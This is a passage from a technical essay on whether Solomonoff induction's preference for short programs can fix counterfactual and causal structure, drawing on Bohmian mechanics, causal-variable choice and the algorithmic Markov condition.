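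A predictor can also have more than one such decomposition. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that every Solomonoff prior can be written as a mixture over any acceptable list of semimeasures, meaning any list derived in the standard way from a list of all monotone machines. Sterkenburg concludes that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing weights for a mixture.

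Leaving mechanisms out of a mixture over semimeasures changes none of the predictions that Solomonoff's predictor makes, so the predictor does not support the objection that the mixture leaves out part of the world. Someone who thinks that mechanisms are real can still raise that objection, and it may be true.

### Swapping two codes

A simple construction shows that the universal machine itself determines little. Suppose U runs A when its tape begins with the code p and C when it begins with the code q, where neither code is a prefix of the other. We can then define a machine V that runs C for p and A for q, and otherwise behaves like U.

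| Tape begins with | U runs | V runs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | A | C | 0101… on both |
| q | C | A | 0101… on both |
| Anything else | Some program | The same program | The same on both |

U and V print the same output for every tape. M depends only on which tapes lead to which outputs, so it is exactly the same for both machines. V is also universal, because every code that lets U reproduce another machine's output lets V do the same.

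Suppose p has 20 bits and q has 23. If we count only these two codes, the prior odds of A against C are 8 to 1 on U and 1 to 8 on V. Other, longer codes may also run A or C on U. V can exchange those too, and finitely many exchanges can bring the odds arbitrarily close to a full reversal, because finitely many codes carry nearly all the weight.

The construction can do more than reverse the odds. A machine that runs C on both p and q assigns the weight of both codes to C instead of A. Another machine could replace A with the variant that prints 0000… when it detects that something is holding x fixed. None of these changes affects any prediction. The total weight of the programs that print 0101… is fixed, but the machine's builder can divide it among their counterfactual structures in almost any way.

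The shortest code for every string has the same length on U as on V, so the translation constant between them is zero. The ranking of A and C still reverses, so the invariance theorem does not prevent such reversals.

Neither the predictor nor the universal machine, taken as a function from tapes to outputs, determines a prior over counterfactual structures. Such a prior also needs a rule for assigning mechanisms to codes. Under one possible rule, the mechanism depends on what the machine does internally, so p stands for A on U and for C on V. Under another, p is a text in a programming language, and the text determines the mechanisms regardless of what the machine does with it. The two rules can lead to opposite answers on V.

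A third option is to have the machine take an intervention as a second input and print the complete record of the variables under that intervention. U and V would then be different functions, because holding x at 1 gives different results for A and C. A prior over programs for such a machine would be a prior over counterfactual structures. But the reasoner would still receive only the output without any intervention, which is the same for A and C.

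One can object that V is contrived, since its instructions contain exceptions only to exchange A and C, while U treats all codes alike. This is a reason to prefer U, but no observation supports that preference, because both machines predict equally well. Sterkenburg allows that someone may find a good argument for a most natural universal machine. Any such argument would have to rest on more than the reliability of the predictions, which justifies all universal machines equally.

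### Particle paths with the same statistics

Physics has a well-studied case of the same problem. Quantum mechanics describes particles by a wave function Ψ, and |Ψ|² gives the probability of finding them at any set of positions. Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, adds that the particles have definite positions at all times. Their velocity is j/|Ψ|², where j is the flow of probability given by Ψ. If the positions start with the distribution |Ψ|², they keep it, so the theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics.

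A different velocity rule can do the same. We can add to j any flow that brings as much into each small region as it takes out. The extra flow changes the particles' paths but not how many are in each place, so the distribution remains |Ψ|². There are infinitely many such flows.

Deotto and Ghirardi, in *Bohmian Mechanics Revisited*, asked whether reasonable physical requirements would leave only Bohm's rule. They required that observers moving at constant velocity relative to each other agree about the particles' paths, even though nobody can detect those paths. They also required that a group of particles move independently of others with which it has no interaction or entanglement. Finally, when a measuring device's pointer is in one of two distant positions, the part of the wave function for the other position should not affect the pointer.

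Several candidate rules failed. Under one, a particle's velocity could depend on unrelated particles. Under another, the velocity depended on an integral over all of space, so the empty part of the wave function affected the pointer. Deotto and Ghirardi constructed rules that pass every test, and concluded that infinitely many theories meet the requirements and give the same statistics but different particle paths.

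Other researchers had proved that the paths exist and are unique under Bohm's own rule, but Deotto and Ghirardi did not carry out the same analysis for their alternatives. They added a factor that suppresses the extra term where the wave function is zero, because the new velocities might not be regular there. For particles with spin, they gave a simpler alternative and considered its regularity easy to prove.

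The equivalence also depends on the starting distribution being |Ψ|². With another starting distribution, different velocity rules could lead to different statistics.

These theories differ in more ways than A, B and C do. A particle with the same starting position actually follows a different path under each rule, so the theories are observationally equivalent without being history-equivalent. They also differ on where the particle would have gone from another starting point. *How (Not) to Understand Weak Measurements of Velocities* (Fankhauser and Dürr, 2023) illustrates this for particles passing through two slits, with the paths under Bohm's rule, the paths under a rule with an added circular flow, and a path with random jumps. All three lead to the same pattern on the screen.

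Some physicists have hoped to observe the paths through weak measurements, which disturb a particle only slightly and give useful information after many repetitions. Such experiments have produced velocities that match Bohm's rule. Fankhauser and Dürr argue that the match is not evidence for the rule, because standard quantum mechanics predicts the same readings without any paths. The readings reveal the particles' actual velocities only if one already assumes Bohm's rule.

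In 2025 an experiment at the University of Twente appeared to challenge Bohm's rule. Photons traveled along a channel and reached a step too high for a classical particle with their energy to cross. Beyond the step, a second channel ran beside the first, and photons leaked into it at a known rate J. Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, use the leak as a clock. At a short distance x past the step, the share of photons in the second channel is about (Jx/v)², so measuring the share gives the speed v. They found speeds of several thousand kilometers per second where, under Bohm's rule, the particles would be almost at rest.

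Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region*, reply that the experiment measures only |Ψ|², which is the same in both theories. They attribute the conflict to the assumption that motion along the channels does not affect how long a particle takes to leak between them. They calculate that, under both theories, this assumption fails beyond a step that is too high.

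Klaers and colleagues reject the diagnosis because they calculate that the leak at short distances follows the same formula whether or not the step is too high. But they accept that Bohm's rule reproduces the measured distribution, and that the distribution does not determine the rule. They construct another Bohm-type model with the same distribution, but in which particles move in both directions at speeds close to the measured one.

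The two groups therefore agree that Bohm's rule and the two-way model give the same probability for any count of photons in the channels, so the counts cannot change the odds between the two models. The measured speed is evidence against Bohm's rule only if we also assume that the leak is a reliable clock for particle motion, and the groups disagree about that assumption.

### Ranking the candidates by length

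Solomonoff induction ranks equivalent programs if the reasoner adopts a rule for assigning mechanisms to codes. On U, A's code is 3 bits shorter than C's, so A is eight times as probable. This ranking comes entirely from the prior. The odds stay at 8 to 1 however many symbols the reasoner observes, and they would have been 1 to 8 if the codes had been exchanged.

Defenders of Bohm's rule also appeal to simplicity, citing a 1992 result that it is the simplest rule of its type that respects two symmetries: the laws look the same to observers in steady relative motion, and they work equally well with time reversed. Fankhauser and Dürr answer that the first symmetry comes from classical mechanics, which Bohm's theory should replace. They also doubt that mathematical simplicity indicates truth, and think it is at best a practical reason for accepting a theory. Deotto and Ghirardi agree that Bohm's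 rule is simpler and more elegant than their alternatives, but decline to choose on that basis.

Sterkenburg argues that the success of Solomonoff's predictor does not justify its preference for short programs, even for ordinary prediction. The predictor succeeds because it gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight, and it would also succeed with many other choices of positive weights. The class of Solomonoff priors stays the same if the programs' bits are generated by biased coin flips instead of fair ones, given suitable universal machines, and a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length.

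A poor choice of prior does limited damage when the hypotheses predict different things. A reasoner that starts out favoring the wrong one makes some wrong predictions, and these shift the odds toward the right one. But A and C predict the same observations, so a reasoner that wrongly favors A makes no wrong predictions as a result, and its mistake is permanent. This holds whether the gap is 3 bits or 3,000, although a reasoner may have better grounds for trusting its prior when the gap is large.

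## How the choice of variables and language changes the answer

Ranking A above C assumes a particular set of variables for writing the programs and a particular universal machine for running them. Choosing different variables can change what "if x had been 1" means, even within the same program. Choosing a different machine does not change that meaning, but it can change which program is more probable.

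### Describing B with a different variable

In B, x and y both flip on every pass, and the program prints y. Let z be x XOR y, which is 0 when x and y are equal and 1 when they differ. Anyone who knows x and z can work out y, because y = x XOR z. We can therefore rewrite B without y:

```
With x and y:  x := 0;  y := 0
               repeat ( print y;  x := 1 − x;  y := 1 − y )

With x and z:  x := 0;  z := 0
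               repeat ( print x XOR z;  x := 1 − x )
```

Flipping x and y together never changes whether they are equal, so z keeps its value. The two versions pass through the same states and print the same symbols from any starting state.

Now suppose x had been 1 at step 3 instead of 0. In the version with x and y, y is still 0 and the program prints 010101… as before. In the version with x and z, z is still 0, so the program prints 1 XOR 0 = 1 at step 3 and 011010… overall. If x is held at 1 throughout, the program prints 0101… in the version with y and 1111… in the version with z.

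| State at step 3 | x | y | z | Printed from step 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0101… |
| x changed, y left alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0101… |
| x changed, z left alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1010… |

Both calculations are correct, because two different states have x equal to 1 and the list of variables determines which one the question is about. When the list has z in place of y, B prints the same symbols as A under every intervention on x alone.

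A and B remain different programs under any recoding, because recoding relabels the states without changing which state comes next. Different states always lead to different states in B, but in A the next state depends only on x, so two states can lead to the same one. A question that specifies the complete state has the same answer in every encoding. For example, if x had been 1 and y had been 0 at the third print, A would print 0 at step 4, while B and C would print 1. At that step x would be 0 in B and 1 in C. The three programs therefore still disagree after any recoding, but a question that mentions only one variable may not have a definite answer.

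In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles at positions P and Q on a line, neither of which affects the other. The variables S = 2P + Q and T = P + 2Q carry the same information as P and Q, but changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. If P is 2 and Q is 3, then S is 7 and T is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second in place changes S to 3 and T to 6. Changing S to 4 while holding T at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4.

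Spirtes also discusses a variable z that is the XOR of two unrelated binary variables, x and y. If z is the only variable on the list, "changing z" could mean flipping x or flipping y, and the list gives no reason to prefer either. In B, flipping y alters the printed symbols and flipping x does not. Spirtes compares z to total cholesterol, the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart attacks, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents them. The effect of lowering the total depends on which kind falls. A randomized experiment would not reveal that the variable was ambiguous.

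Researchers have proposed different tests of whether two models with different variables describe the same causal system. Under the test in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), interventions in one model must correspond to interventions in the other that have the same results, and interventions that work together in one must also work together in the other. This correspondence lets someone heating a gas reason about temperature and pressure without following the molecules. Both versions of B can pass if we allow interventions on two variables at once, because holding x at 1 and leaving z alone amounts to holding x and y both at 1.

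*Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) requires equivalent models to agree on all the "essential" causal information that their common variables can express. The versions of B share x and the printed symbol but differ on whether x affects the symbol, so they don't meet this requirement.

### Grue variables and the search for better ones

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. All the emeralds observed so far have been both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one. The mention of observation makes grue look contrived, but someone who grew up with "grue" and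 its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention observation to define green.

The variables of B have the same symmetry, since z is x XOR y and y is x XOR z. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) examines a common answer to Goodman's puzzle, which is that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. This answer cannot help to choose variables for B because it relies on already knowing what would have stayed the same, which is the point in dispute for B.

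Eberhardt considers how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could narrow the choice of variables. Checking whether a system is stable does not narrow it, because a recoded linear system settles into an equilibrium whenever the original does. Eberhardt assumes that the noise stays constant while the system settles, and leaves open whether the results hold when new noise arrives at every step.

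The philosopher James Woodward proposed seven criteria for good variables in 2016. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists them:

1. There is a clear answer to what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
2. Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
3. It can in principle change independently of the others.
4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition, under which causally unconnected variables are statistically independent.
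5. The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.
6. The relationships remain stable when background conditions change.
7. The resulting graph represents the causal dependencies accurately.

Most of these criteria do not distinguish between the two versions of B. The variable z is ambiguous on its own, but it is as definite as y when paired with x. In each version, both variables can take either value regardless of the other's value, and the rules are deterministic and work from every starting state. The last criterion can distinguish the versions only with an independent way to tell which dependencies are real.

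The Markov condition does better, but applying it takes more data than the reasoner has. If many copies of B start with x and y set by independent fair coin flips, x and z are also independent, and both versions satisfy the condition. If instead y starts at 1 with probability 0.9, then z is 1 with probability 0.9 when x is 0 and with probability 0.1 when x is 1. This makes x and z correlated although neither affects the other and they have no common cause, which counts against using them together. But a reasoner inside B sees only one run from one starting state, and never sees x. Even with unlimited data, the condition may not pick out one set of variables. Spirtes notes that infinitely many recodings satisfy it for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

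Preferring simpler descriptions also gives an awkward result, because the original question has no definite meaning in the simplest description of B. The version with x and y is simpler than the version with x and z in one respect, because it prints a single variable instead of combining two. But we can also describe B with y and z. In that version y flips, z never changes, and the program prints y, so it needs one instruction fewer than the version with x and y. Since x is now just a name for y XOR z, "if x had been 1" is ambiguous again.

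Another possible test is whether an intervention is local. In Spirtes's example, the particles occupy separate places, so changing S without changing T would require coordinated changes in both places at the same moment. No mechanism could do this reliably without a faster-than-light signal. Spirtes accepts that this may make the positions the right variables in that case, but doubts that it helps in general. Predictions about an intervention apply even if it happens by accident, so they do not depend on whether anyone could produce it reliably. Many variables of interest, such as GDP and inflation, also do not occupy separate places. For a program, the nearest thing to a place is a memory cell. Changing x without changing y is local on a machine that stores x and y, but on a machine that stores x and z, changing only the cell for x also changes y.

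In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes starting from the effect of interest. An intervention is then well-defined if that effect is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. For B, this would mean stating whether the question is about the effect of x with y unchanged or with z unchanged. Each question has a clear answer, and a person's purpose may give them reason to ask one rather than the other.

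Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2003 theory of causal explanation does not effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it either gives no grounds for preferring the high-level explanations of sciences such as biology and psychology or favors explanations that are too abstract. Rice objects that the later criteria help only scientists who aim at causal explanation. Rice gives priority to practical limits, such as which measurements and mathematical techniques are available, and warns against concluding that the variables in a successful model are nature's own. These limits do not help the reasoner in B, because its measurements are the same whether the hidden variable is x or z.

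Other philosophers, following David Lewis, look for variables that represent natural properties. Rice objects that identifying them seems to require either metaphysicians' intuitions or a final physics that nobody has. The philosopher Robert Batterman offers physical reasons instead. A theorem relating fluctuations to energy dissipation suggests that certain quantities at scales between atoms and everyday objects are the right ones for describing materials. Rice accepts that such results matter where they exist, but points out that much of science has no comparable theorem.

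One can also accept that causal claims are relative to a set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward originally defined causation this way but later dropped the relativity from the most general notion of cause. The paper's title defends the original approach. On that view, x affects B's output relative to x and z but not relative to x and y, and there is no further question about which is correct. Someone who knew everything about how B's states follow one another would still need to choose variables before saying what x does.

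### Neth's dilemma

A prior over programs depends on the choice of universal machine, even when the variables are agreed on. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth connects this to Goodman's puzzle. A program that prints only 0s is shorter than one that prints ten 0s followed by 1s on a machine that most programmers would find natural, but longer on a "gruesome" machine. After seeing ten 0s, a reasoner using the natural machine may expect another 0, while one using the gruesome machine expects a 1.

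Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that the disagreement disappears with enough data. For any two universal machines U and V there is a positive number c such that, for every string x,

M_U(x) ≥ c · M_V(x),

where M_U and M_V are the Solomonoff priors on the two machines. The same holds with the machines exchanged, though perhaps with a different c. Neither prior can therefore give probability zero to something that the other considers possible. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that the two reasoners' probabilities for all future observations almost surely come together.

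Critics also object that Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, and defenders reply that computers can approximate them. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the defense that different Solomonoff priors converge, because their computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders must therefore either accept that the choice of machine may matter forever or keep convergence in a theory that no scientist or AI system can follow.

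The choice between A and C is a problem on both sides of this dilemma. The convergence theorem is about the probabilities of observations, and "A computes the world" is not a statement about observations. Two machines that are identical except that their codes for A and C are swapped already agree on every prediction, so more data cannot bring their rankings of A and C together.

Giving up computability therefore solves only the problem of prediction. Ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power on different machines would reach the same forecasts, but could disagree forever about what would have happened if x had been 1.

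### Averaging over machines

If no single computer is the right one to use, it may be possible to average over all of them. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for a way to weight them without anyone having to choose the weights. A computer fed random bits will sometimes read a code that makes it imitate another computer, which may then read a code for yet another. Contrived computers should be hard to imitate, so they should turn up rarely. If the frequencies settled into a stable distribution, it would give each computer a weight that did not depend on which computer came first.

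Müller proved that no stable distribution exists over the set of all computers. Restricting the process to a smaller set can help, but then someone has to choose the set.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, instead leaves the weights open and lets data change them. A hyperprior H assigns a weight to each universal machine Uᵢ, and the reasoner predicts with the average

P_H(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) P(x | Uᵢ),

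where P(x | Uᵢ) is the probability that the Solomonoff prior on Uᵢ gives to x. The purpose is to describe learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. After each sequence, the reasoner multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to that sequence. Machines that predict the collection well gain weight relative to the others.

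Young proves that the averages obtained in this way are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. One half of the proof shows that every such average is a Solomonoff prior. Each prior in the average is a mixture of semimeasures, so multiplying the weights at the two levels gives a single mixture with positive weight on every one of those semimeasures.

The other half shows that every Solomonoff prior is such an average. Let ξ be any Solomonoff prior and let c be any average over all the Solomonoff priors. Since ξ is a mixture of all computably approximable semimeasures, it already includes c with some positive weight. Removing a small part δ of that weight and rescaling what remains gives another Solomonoff prior ξ′, with

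ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc.

The right side is a weighted average of Solomonoff priors, and each has positive weight because c includes them all. Any prior produced by averaging could therefore also be obtained by choosing one machine.

Young also proves that if the machine that generates the data has weight w in the hyperprior, the total excess prediction loss is less than log₂(1/w) bits, however large the collection. For example, a weight of 1/1024 gives a limit of 10 bits. Because this limit stays fixed as the collection grows, the average excess loss per sequence approaches zero.

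The hyperprior still has to be chosen, and Young compares this choice to the choice of machine in ordinary Solomonoff induction. A different hyperprior can reverse the ranking of A and C. In the earlier example of exchanged codes, A has 8/9 of the two codes' combined weight on machine U and 1/9 on machine V. A's average share then depends on H as follows.

| Weight on U | Weight on V | Odds of A to C |
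|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 25 to 11 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 11 to 25 |

Data will not correct these weights, because U and V give every sequence the same probability.

The even odds in the middle row depend on which machines are in the average. If we add a machine that runs C on both codes and give all three machines equal weight, C becomes twice as probable as A. A hyperprior also cannot give equal weight to every universal machine, because there are infinitely many and the weights must add up to at most 1.

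Young's main concern is that the method considers programs and machines separately and only by their outputs. A practical version might combine those that make identical predictions, which would save work without affecting predictions. But it would also merge A, B and C into one hypothesis that no longer specifies what x does.

### Using what the reasoner already has

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give up the search for an absolute standard of simplicity. They observe that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, because a code can give the shortest descriptions to whatever is most probable under the prior. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a description can be for a reasoner who already has certain information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet"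 are enough to identify it for someone who knows where to find a copy.

Formally, the reasoner's universal machine has an extra tape q that holds all the information the reasoner already has. A program can look things up on q, so if q contains an interpreter for another programming language, the program only needs to specify where the interpreter is. The choice of underlying machine then matters much less, because using any language the reasoner has access to adds little to the program's length.

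Ebtekar and colleagues call the combination of machine and tape an information vantage point. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than q from that vantage point only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks, which no small program can create from nothing.

This gives a reason to use one language over another. A reasoner does not choose its vantage point, just as an AI system does not choose the computer and files its engineers give it. The prior then depends on the reasoner's actual situation and much less on an arbitrary choice of machine.

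However, the guarantee does not help choose between A and C, because it limits errors in predicting observations, and the two programs print the same observations. A reasoner whose tape contains a library in which A is short will favor A, while one with a different library may favor C, even if both live in the same world and receive the same observations. Their libraries would explain why they disagree, but what would have happened in that world if x had been 1 does not depend on either library.

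## What a preference for short programs can settle

A's code was 3 bits shorter than C's on one universal machine and 3 bits longer on another. Other pairs of programs differ so much in length that no ordinary change of machine changes which is shorter. In these cases, a preference for short programs can settle some questions about what would have happened.

### A thousand matching bits

Suppose the reasoner now sees both x and y. At each of 1,000 steps, x looks like a fair coin flip, and y equals x. The following four programs all print this record. Here a and b are lists of 1,000 bits that a program stores in its code.

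```
Two lists:  x(t) := a(t)    y(t) := b(t)
x sets y:   x(t) := a(t)    y(t) := x(t)
y sets x:   y(t) := a(t)    x(t) := y(t)
Hidden u:   u(t) := a(t)    x(t) := u(t)    y(t) := u(t)
```

In the program with two lists, a and b happen to have the same contents. Storing both takes about 2,000 bits, plus a few dozen for the instructions. Each of the other programs stores one list and needs about 1,000 bits plus instructions. Compressing the lists would hardly ever help, because there are 2^1000 possible lists but fewer than 2^981 programs of 980 bits or less. Fewer than one list in 500,000 therefore has a program that saves 20 bits or more.

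The record cannot change the odds between these programs, but the prior favors each program with one list over the program with two lists by a factor of about 2^1000, or 10^301.

Programs that draw their bits at random as they run lead to the same factor. A program that flips separate coins for x and y gives each pair of values a probability of 1/4, while one that flips a single coin and copies the result gives each matching pair a probability of 1/2. Each matching step doubles the odds in favor of copying, so 1,000 matching steps multiply the odds by 2^1000. These two programs are not observationally equivalent, so here the factor is ordinary evidence, not a preference built into the prior.

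The gap in length between the coincidence program and the copying program grows by one bit per step. If translating a program between two machines adds at most c bits in either direction, the gaps on the two machines differ by at most 2c. With c = 300, the copying program must be shorter on both machines after a little more than 600 steps. This assumes that nobody chooses the machine after seeing the data, and that translation preserves mechanisms, as an interpreter does when it follows a program instruction by instruction. If a machine fills two lists from the same 1,000-bit code, the lists have a common source even if someone declares them unconnected, because flipping one bit of the code would change both.

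The programs with one list differ in length by a few bits, whether the record has a thousand steps or a billion. Suppose the instructions take 40 bits when x sets y, 43 when y sets x and 48 when a hidden u sets both. In another language, the standard command for reading a stored list might write to y, which could make the program where y sets x shorter than the one where x sets y. A command that sends one value to two variables could make the program with u the shortest of all.

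The table shows what would have happened to the other variable after a change at a single step.

| Program | Flip the stored bit behind x | Flip x alone | Flip y alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | y stays the same | y stays the same | x stays the same |
| x sets y | y flips | y flips | x stays the same |
| y sets x | y flips | y stays the same | x flips |
| Hidden u | y flips | y stays the same | x stays the same |

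Once the reasoner has ruled out coincidence, it can conclude that y would have been different if the source of x had been different. It still cannot tell what would have happened to y if x alone had changed.

Simplicity does even less to separate A, B and C. In program B, x and y flip separately and agree only by coincidence. But "start at 0 and keep flipping" is so short that stating it twice adds only a few bits, so B remains only slightly longer than the other two programs however long the pattern continues.

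### Information that two strings share

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) built a general theory of such cases in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. Statistical methods usually infer causes from many repeated samples. Janzing and Schölkopf wanted to infer them from single objects, as people do when they notice that two texts are too similar to have been written independently.

Write x* for the shortest program that prints x, K(x) for its length as before, and K(y | x*) for the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x* as input. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

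I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y | x*).

This is how many fewer bits it takes to describe y when the shortest description of x is known. Up to a constant, it equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), so it is the same if x and y are swapped. For the matching lists, it is about 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits. For two unrelated random lists, it is about 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits.

Two long strings can be identical and still share little information. In Janzing and Schölkopf's example, two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, beginning 11001001. Someone who didn't recognize these as the digits of π would think the two had conferred. But a short program prints the digits, so the strings share only a little information, and both people could easily have thought of π independently.

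The amount of shared information also depends on what one already knows. Any two human genomes have much in common, but most of that no longer counts as shared information once a description of the typical human genome is given. Substantial sharing beyond that suggests that the two people are relatives. Similarly, if the reasoner's library already contained the 1,000-bit list, two separate programs could each look it up with a short instruction, and the match would no longer be improbable.

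The algorithmic Markov condition connects shared information to causal graphs. It applies to strings x₁, …, xₙ whose causal relations form a graph without loops. For each string xⱼ, let paⱼ be its direct causes and ndⱼ the other strings that it does not affect. The condition is

I(xⱼ : ndⱼ | paⱼ*) ≈ 0,

where ≈ means equality up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. In words, once we have the shortest description of a string's direct causes, the strings it does not affect provide no further help in describing it. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this is equivalent to

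K(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*),

so the shortest description of everything consists of a description of each string in terms of its direct causes.

For the matching lists, the left side is about 1,000 bits. A graph with no arrows violates the condition because its right side is 2,000 bits. With an arrow from x to y, the right side is 1,000 bits for x plus almost nothing for y given x. An arrow from y to x or a hidden common cause gives the same total. The condition therefore requires some causal link but does not determine which one.

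A third list can narrow the choice. Suppose x and y are now unrelated random lists, and z is 1 at exactly the steps where both are 1. If x and y cause z, the total is 1,000 + 1,000 + 0 = 2,000 bits, which matches the joint complexity. If z causes x and y separately, z takes about 811 bits, and x and y take about 689 each given z. This total of 2,189 bits violates the condition because it exceeds the joint complexity by 189 bits, and the excess grows with the length of the lists.

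However, if z causes x and y and x also causes y, then y takes only about 500 bits given the other two lists. The total is again 2,000 because we can describe a record in any order without waste, as long as each item may depend on all the earlier ones. To exclude the graph with the extra arrow, researchers usually add a postulate called faithfulness, which favors graphs that imply every independence in the data, such as the one between x and y.

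The Markov condition is a postulate, although Janzing and Schölkopf derive it from a model of causation. In the model, a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an additional input of its own. The derivation is a proof, but it assumes that these additional inputs share no information, which already excludes coincidences among them. They treat the independence of mechanisms as a first principle, and they point out that defending it with the rule that similarities need a causal explanation would be circular in their theory.

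Applying the condition to particular strings also requires judgment. Janzing and Schölkopf do not say how much shared information is enough to reject a graph, because a constant that does not depend on the strings has no fixed size when there are only two strings. No one can compute this amount either. Finding a short program that turns x into y does not prove that they share much information, since x may follow a simple rule nobody has found, and failing to find such a program does not prove that they share none.

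### Independence of cause and mechanism

To find the direction between two variables, Janzing and Schölkopf adopt a further postulate, which they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx. It concerns probability distributions. Suppose a source produces values of X with distribution P(X), and a machine turns them into values of Y with probabilities P(Y | X). If X causes Y and nothing else connects the source and the machine, the design of one should reveal nothing about the design of the other. The shortest description of the joint distribution should then consist of two separate descriptions:

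K(P(X, Y)) ≈ K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).

In their main example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y given X has a normal distribution with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. If X causes Y, the source is a fair coin and the machine needs the numbers μ, λ and σ. If Y causes X, the source needs all three numbers to produce Y, whose distribution has two peaks. The machine must then set X to 1 with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve in Y, centered on μ and with a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Unless the curve exactly fits the peaks, the distribution of Y given X will not be normal.

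If each of μ, λ, σ and λ/σ² takes 20 bits, separate descriptions take 60 bits for the direction from X to Y and 100 for the direction from Y to X. The postulate therefore rules out the direction from Y to X. But the 40-bit gap doesn't grow with the number of readings and is smaller than many translation constants.

More complex mechanisms can produce larger gaps. In one of Janzing and Schölkopf's constructions, the source and the machine each take n bits to describe, so the direction from X to Y takes 2n bits and the reverse takes 4n. They prove that, up to a constant, one direction can never take more than twice as many bits as the other. In another example, a source always emits the same random string, and a machine removes some bits from one end or the other. With a string of 1,000 bits and cuts of 200, two runs may reveal the direction. If y is missing the last 200 bits in one run and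 the first 200 in the other, a machine that produced x from y would have to restore both missing pieces, so it would need to contain 400 bits that matched the source.

A preference for short programs leads to these conclusions only with the postulate. A program can store μ, λ and σ once and use them to calculate both the two-peaked distribution and the S-shaped curve. It can then generate Y first and set X from Y. The extra formulas add a fixed number of bits, but the program doesn't need to store any number twice. Similarly, a program can store the 1,000-bit string once and use it both to produce y and to restore the missing pieces. The large gaps appear only if we require separate descriptions of the source and the machine, as the postulate does.

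Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, describe a case in which the two principles conflict. X has variance σ², and Y equals X plus noise with the same variance. The shortest description of the data may well have X cause Y and store σ only once. The postulate rejects this structure because the source and the machine share a number. Wendong and colleagues also argue that neither the postulate nor the algorithmic Markov condition implies the other. The condition is about strings, and a distribution can be written as many strings.

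*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) brings the two closer by adding the mechanisms to the causal graph as objects with no causes. The Markov condition then implies that the mechanisms share no information. This still assumes that nothing influenced them jointly. An engineer who designed both the source and the machine would be a common cause, and the two designs might well be related.

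The postulate can also apply when Y is an exact function of X. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) assumes that the distribution of X and the function are independent, and acknowledges that this is informal. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X². The values of Y are concentrated near 0, where the function is flat. Their density is 1/(2√Y), which is also the slope of the inverse function √Y. If Y were the cause, its distribution and its mechanism would match exactly for no apparent reason. If Y is instead a copy of X, so that Y = X, the slope is 1 everywhere and both directions have the same distribution and the same function. The postulate therefore cannot determine which of the two matching lists is the copy.

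Recent methods still build on the postulate. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) and *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) both start from relations between complexities that hold up to a constant. These complexities are uncomputable, so such methods instead measure description lengths with particular families of models. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) warns that earlier methods of this type use the inequality between the two directions only as a "philosophical foundation", which does not guarantee that they find the correct direction. Another difficulty, noted in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009), is that data never completely determine a joint distribution. Even a coin's probability of heads can be uncomputable, which would make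 the complexity of its distribution infinite.

Wendong and colleagues look for causal direction in data from several environments. Suppose the distribution of X differs between countries while the mechanism from X to Y stays the same. A description from X to Y can store this mechanism once and reuse it. In the reverse direction, both the distribution of Y and the mechanism from Y to X generally change. In one of their experiments with five environments, the description from X to Y needs 8 distinct parameter values, and their parameters imply that the reverse description needs 11.

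The advantage can grow with the number of environments, but only in languages that store each mechanism as a separate item, like those that Wendong and colleagues study. A general program could store each country's distribution of X once and calculate the reverse distributions from it, which again adds a fixed amount to the program's length. Wendong and colleagues define "X algorithmically causes Y" as a property of the program that a selection method picks, and call the preference between theories of causality "fundamentally subjective". They do not claim to recover a true causal direction from such data.

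### Cases that never arise

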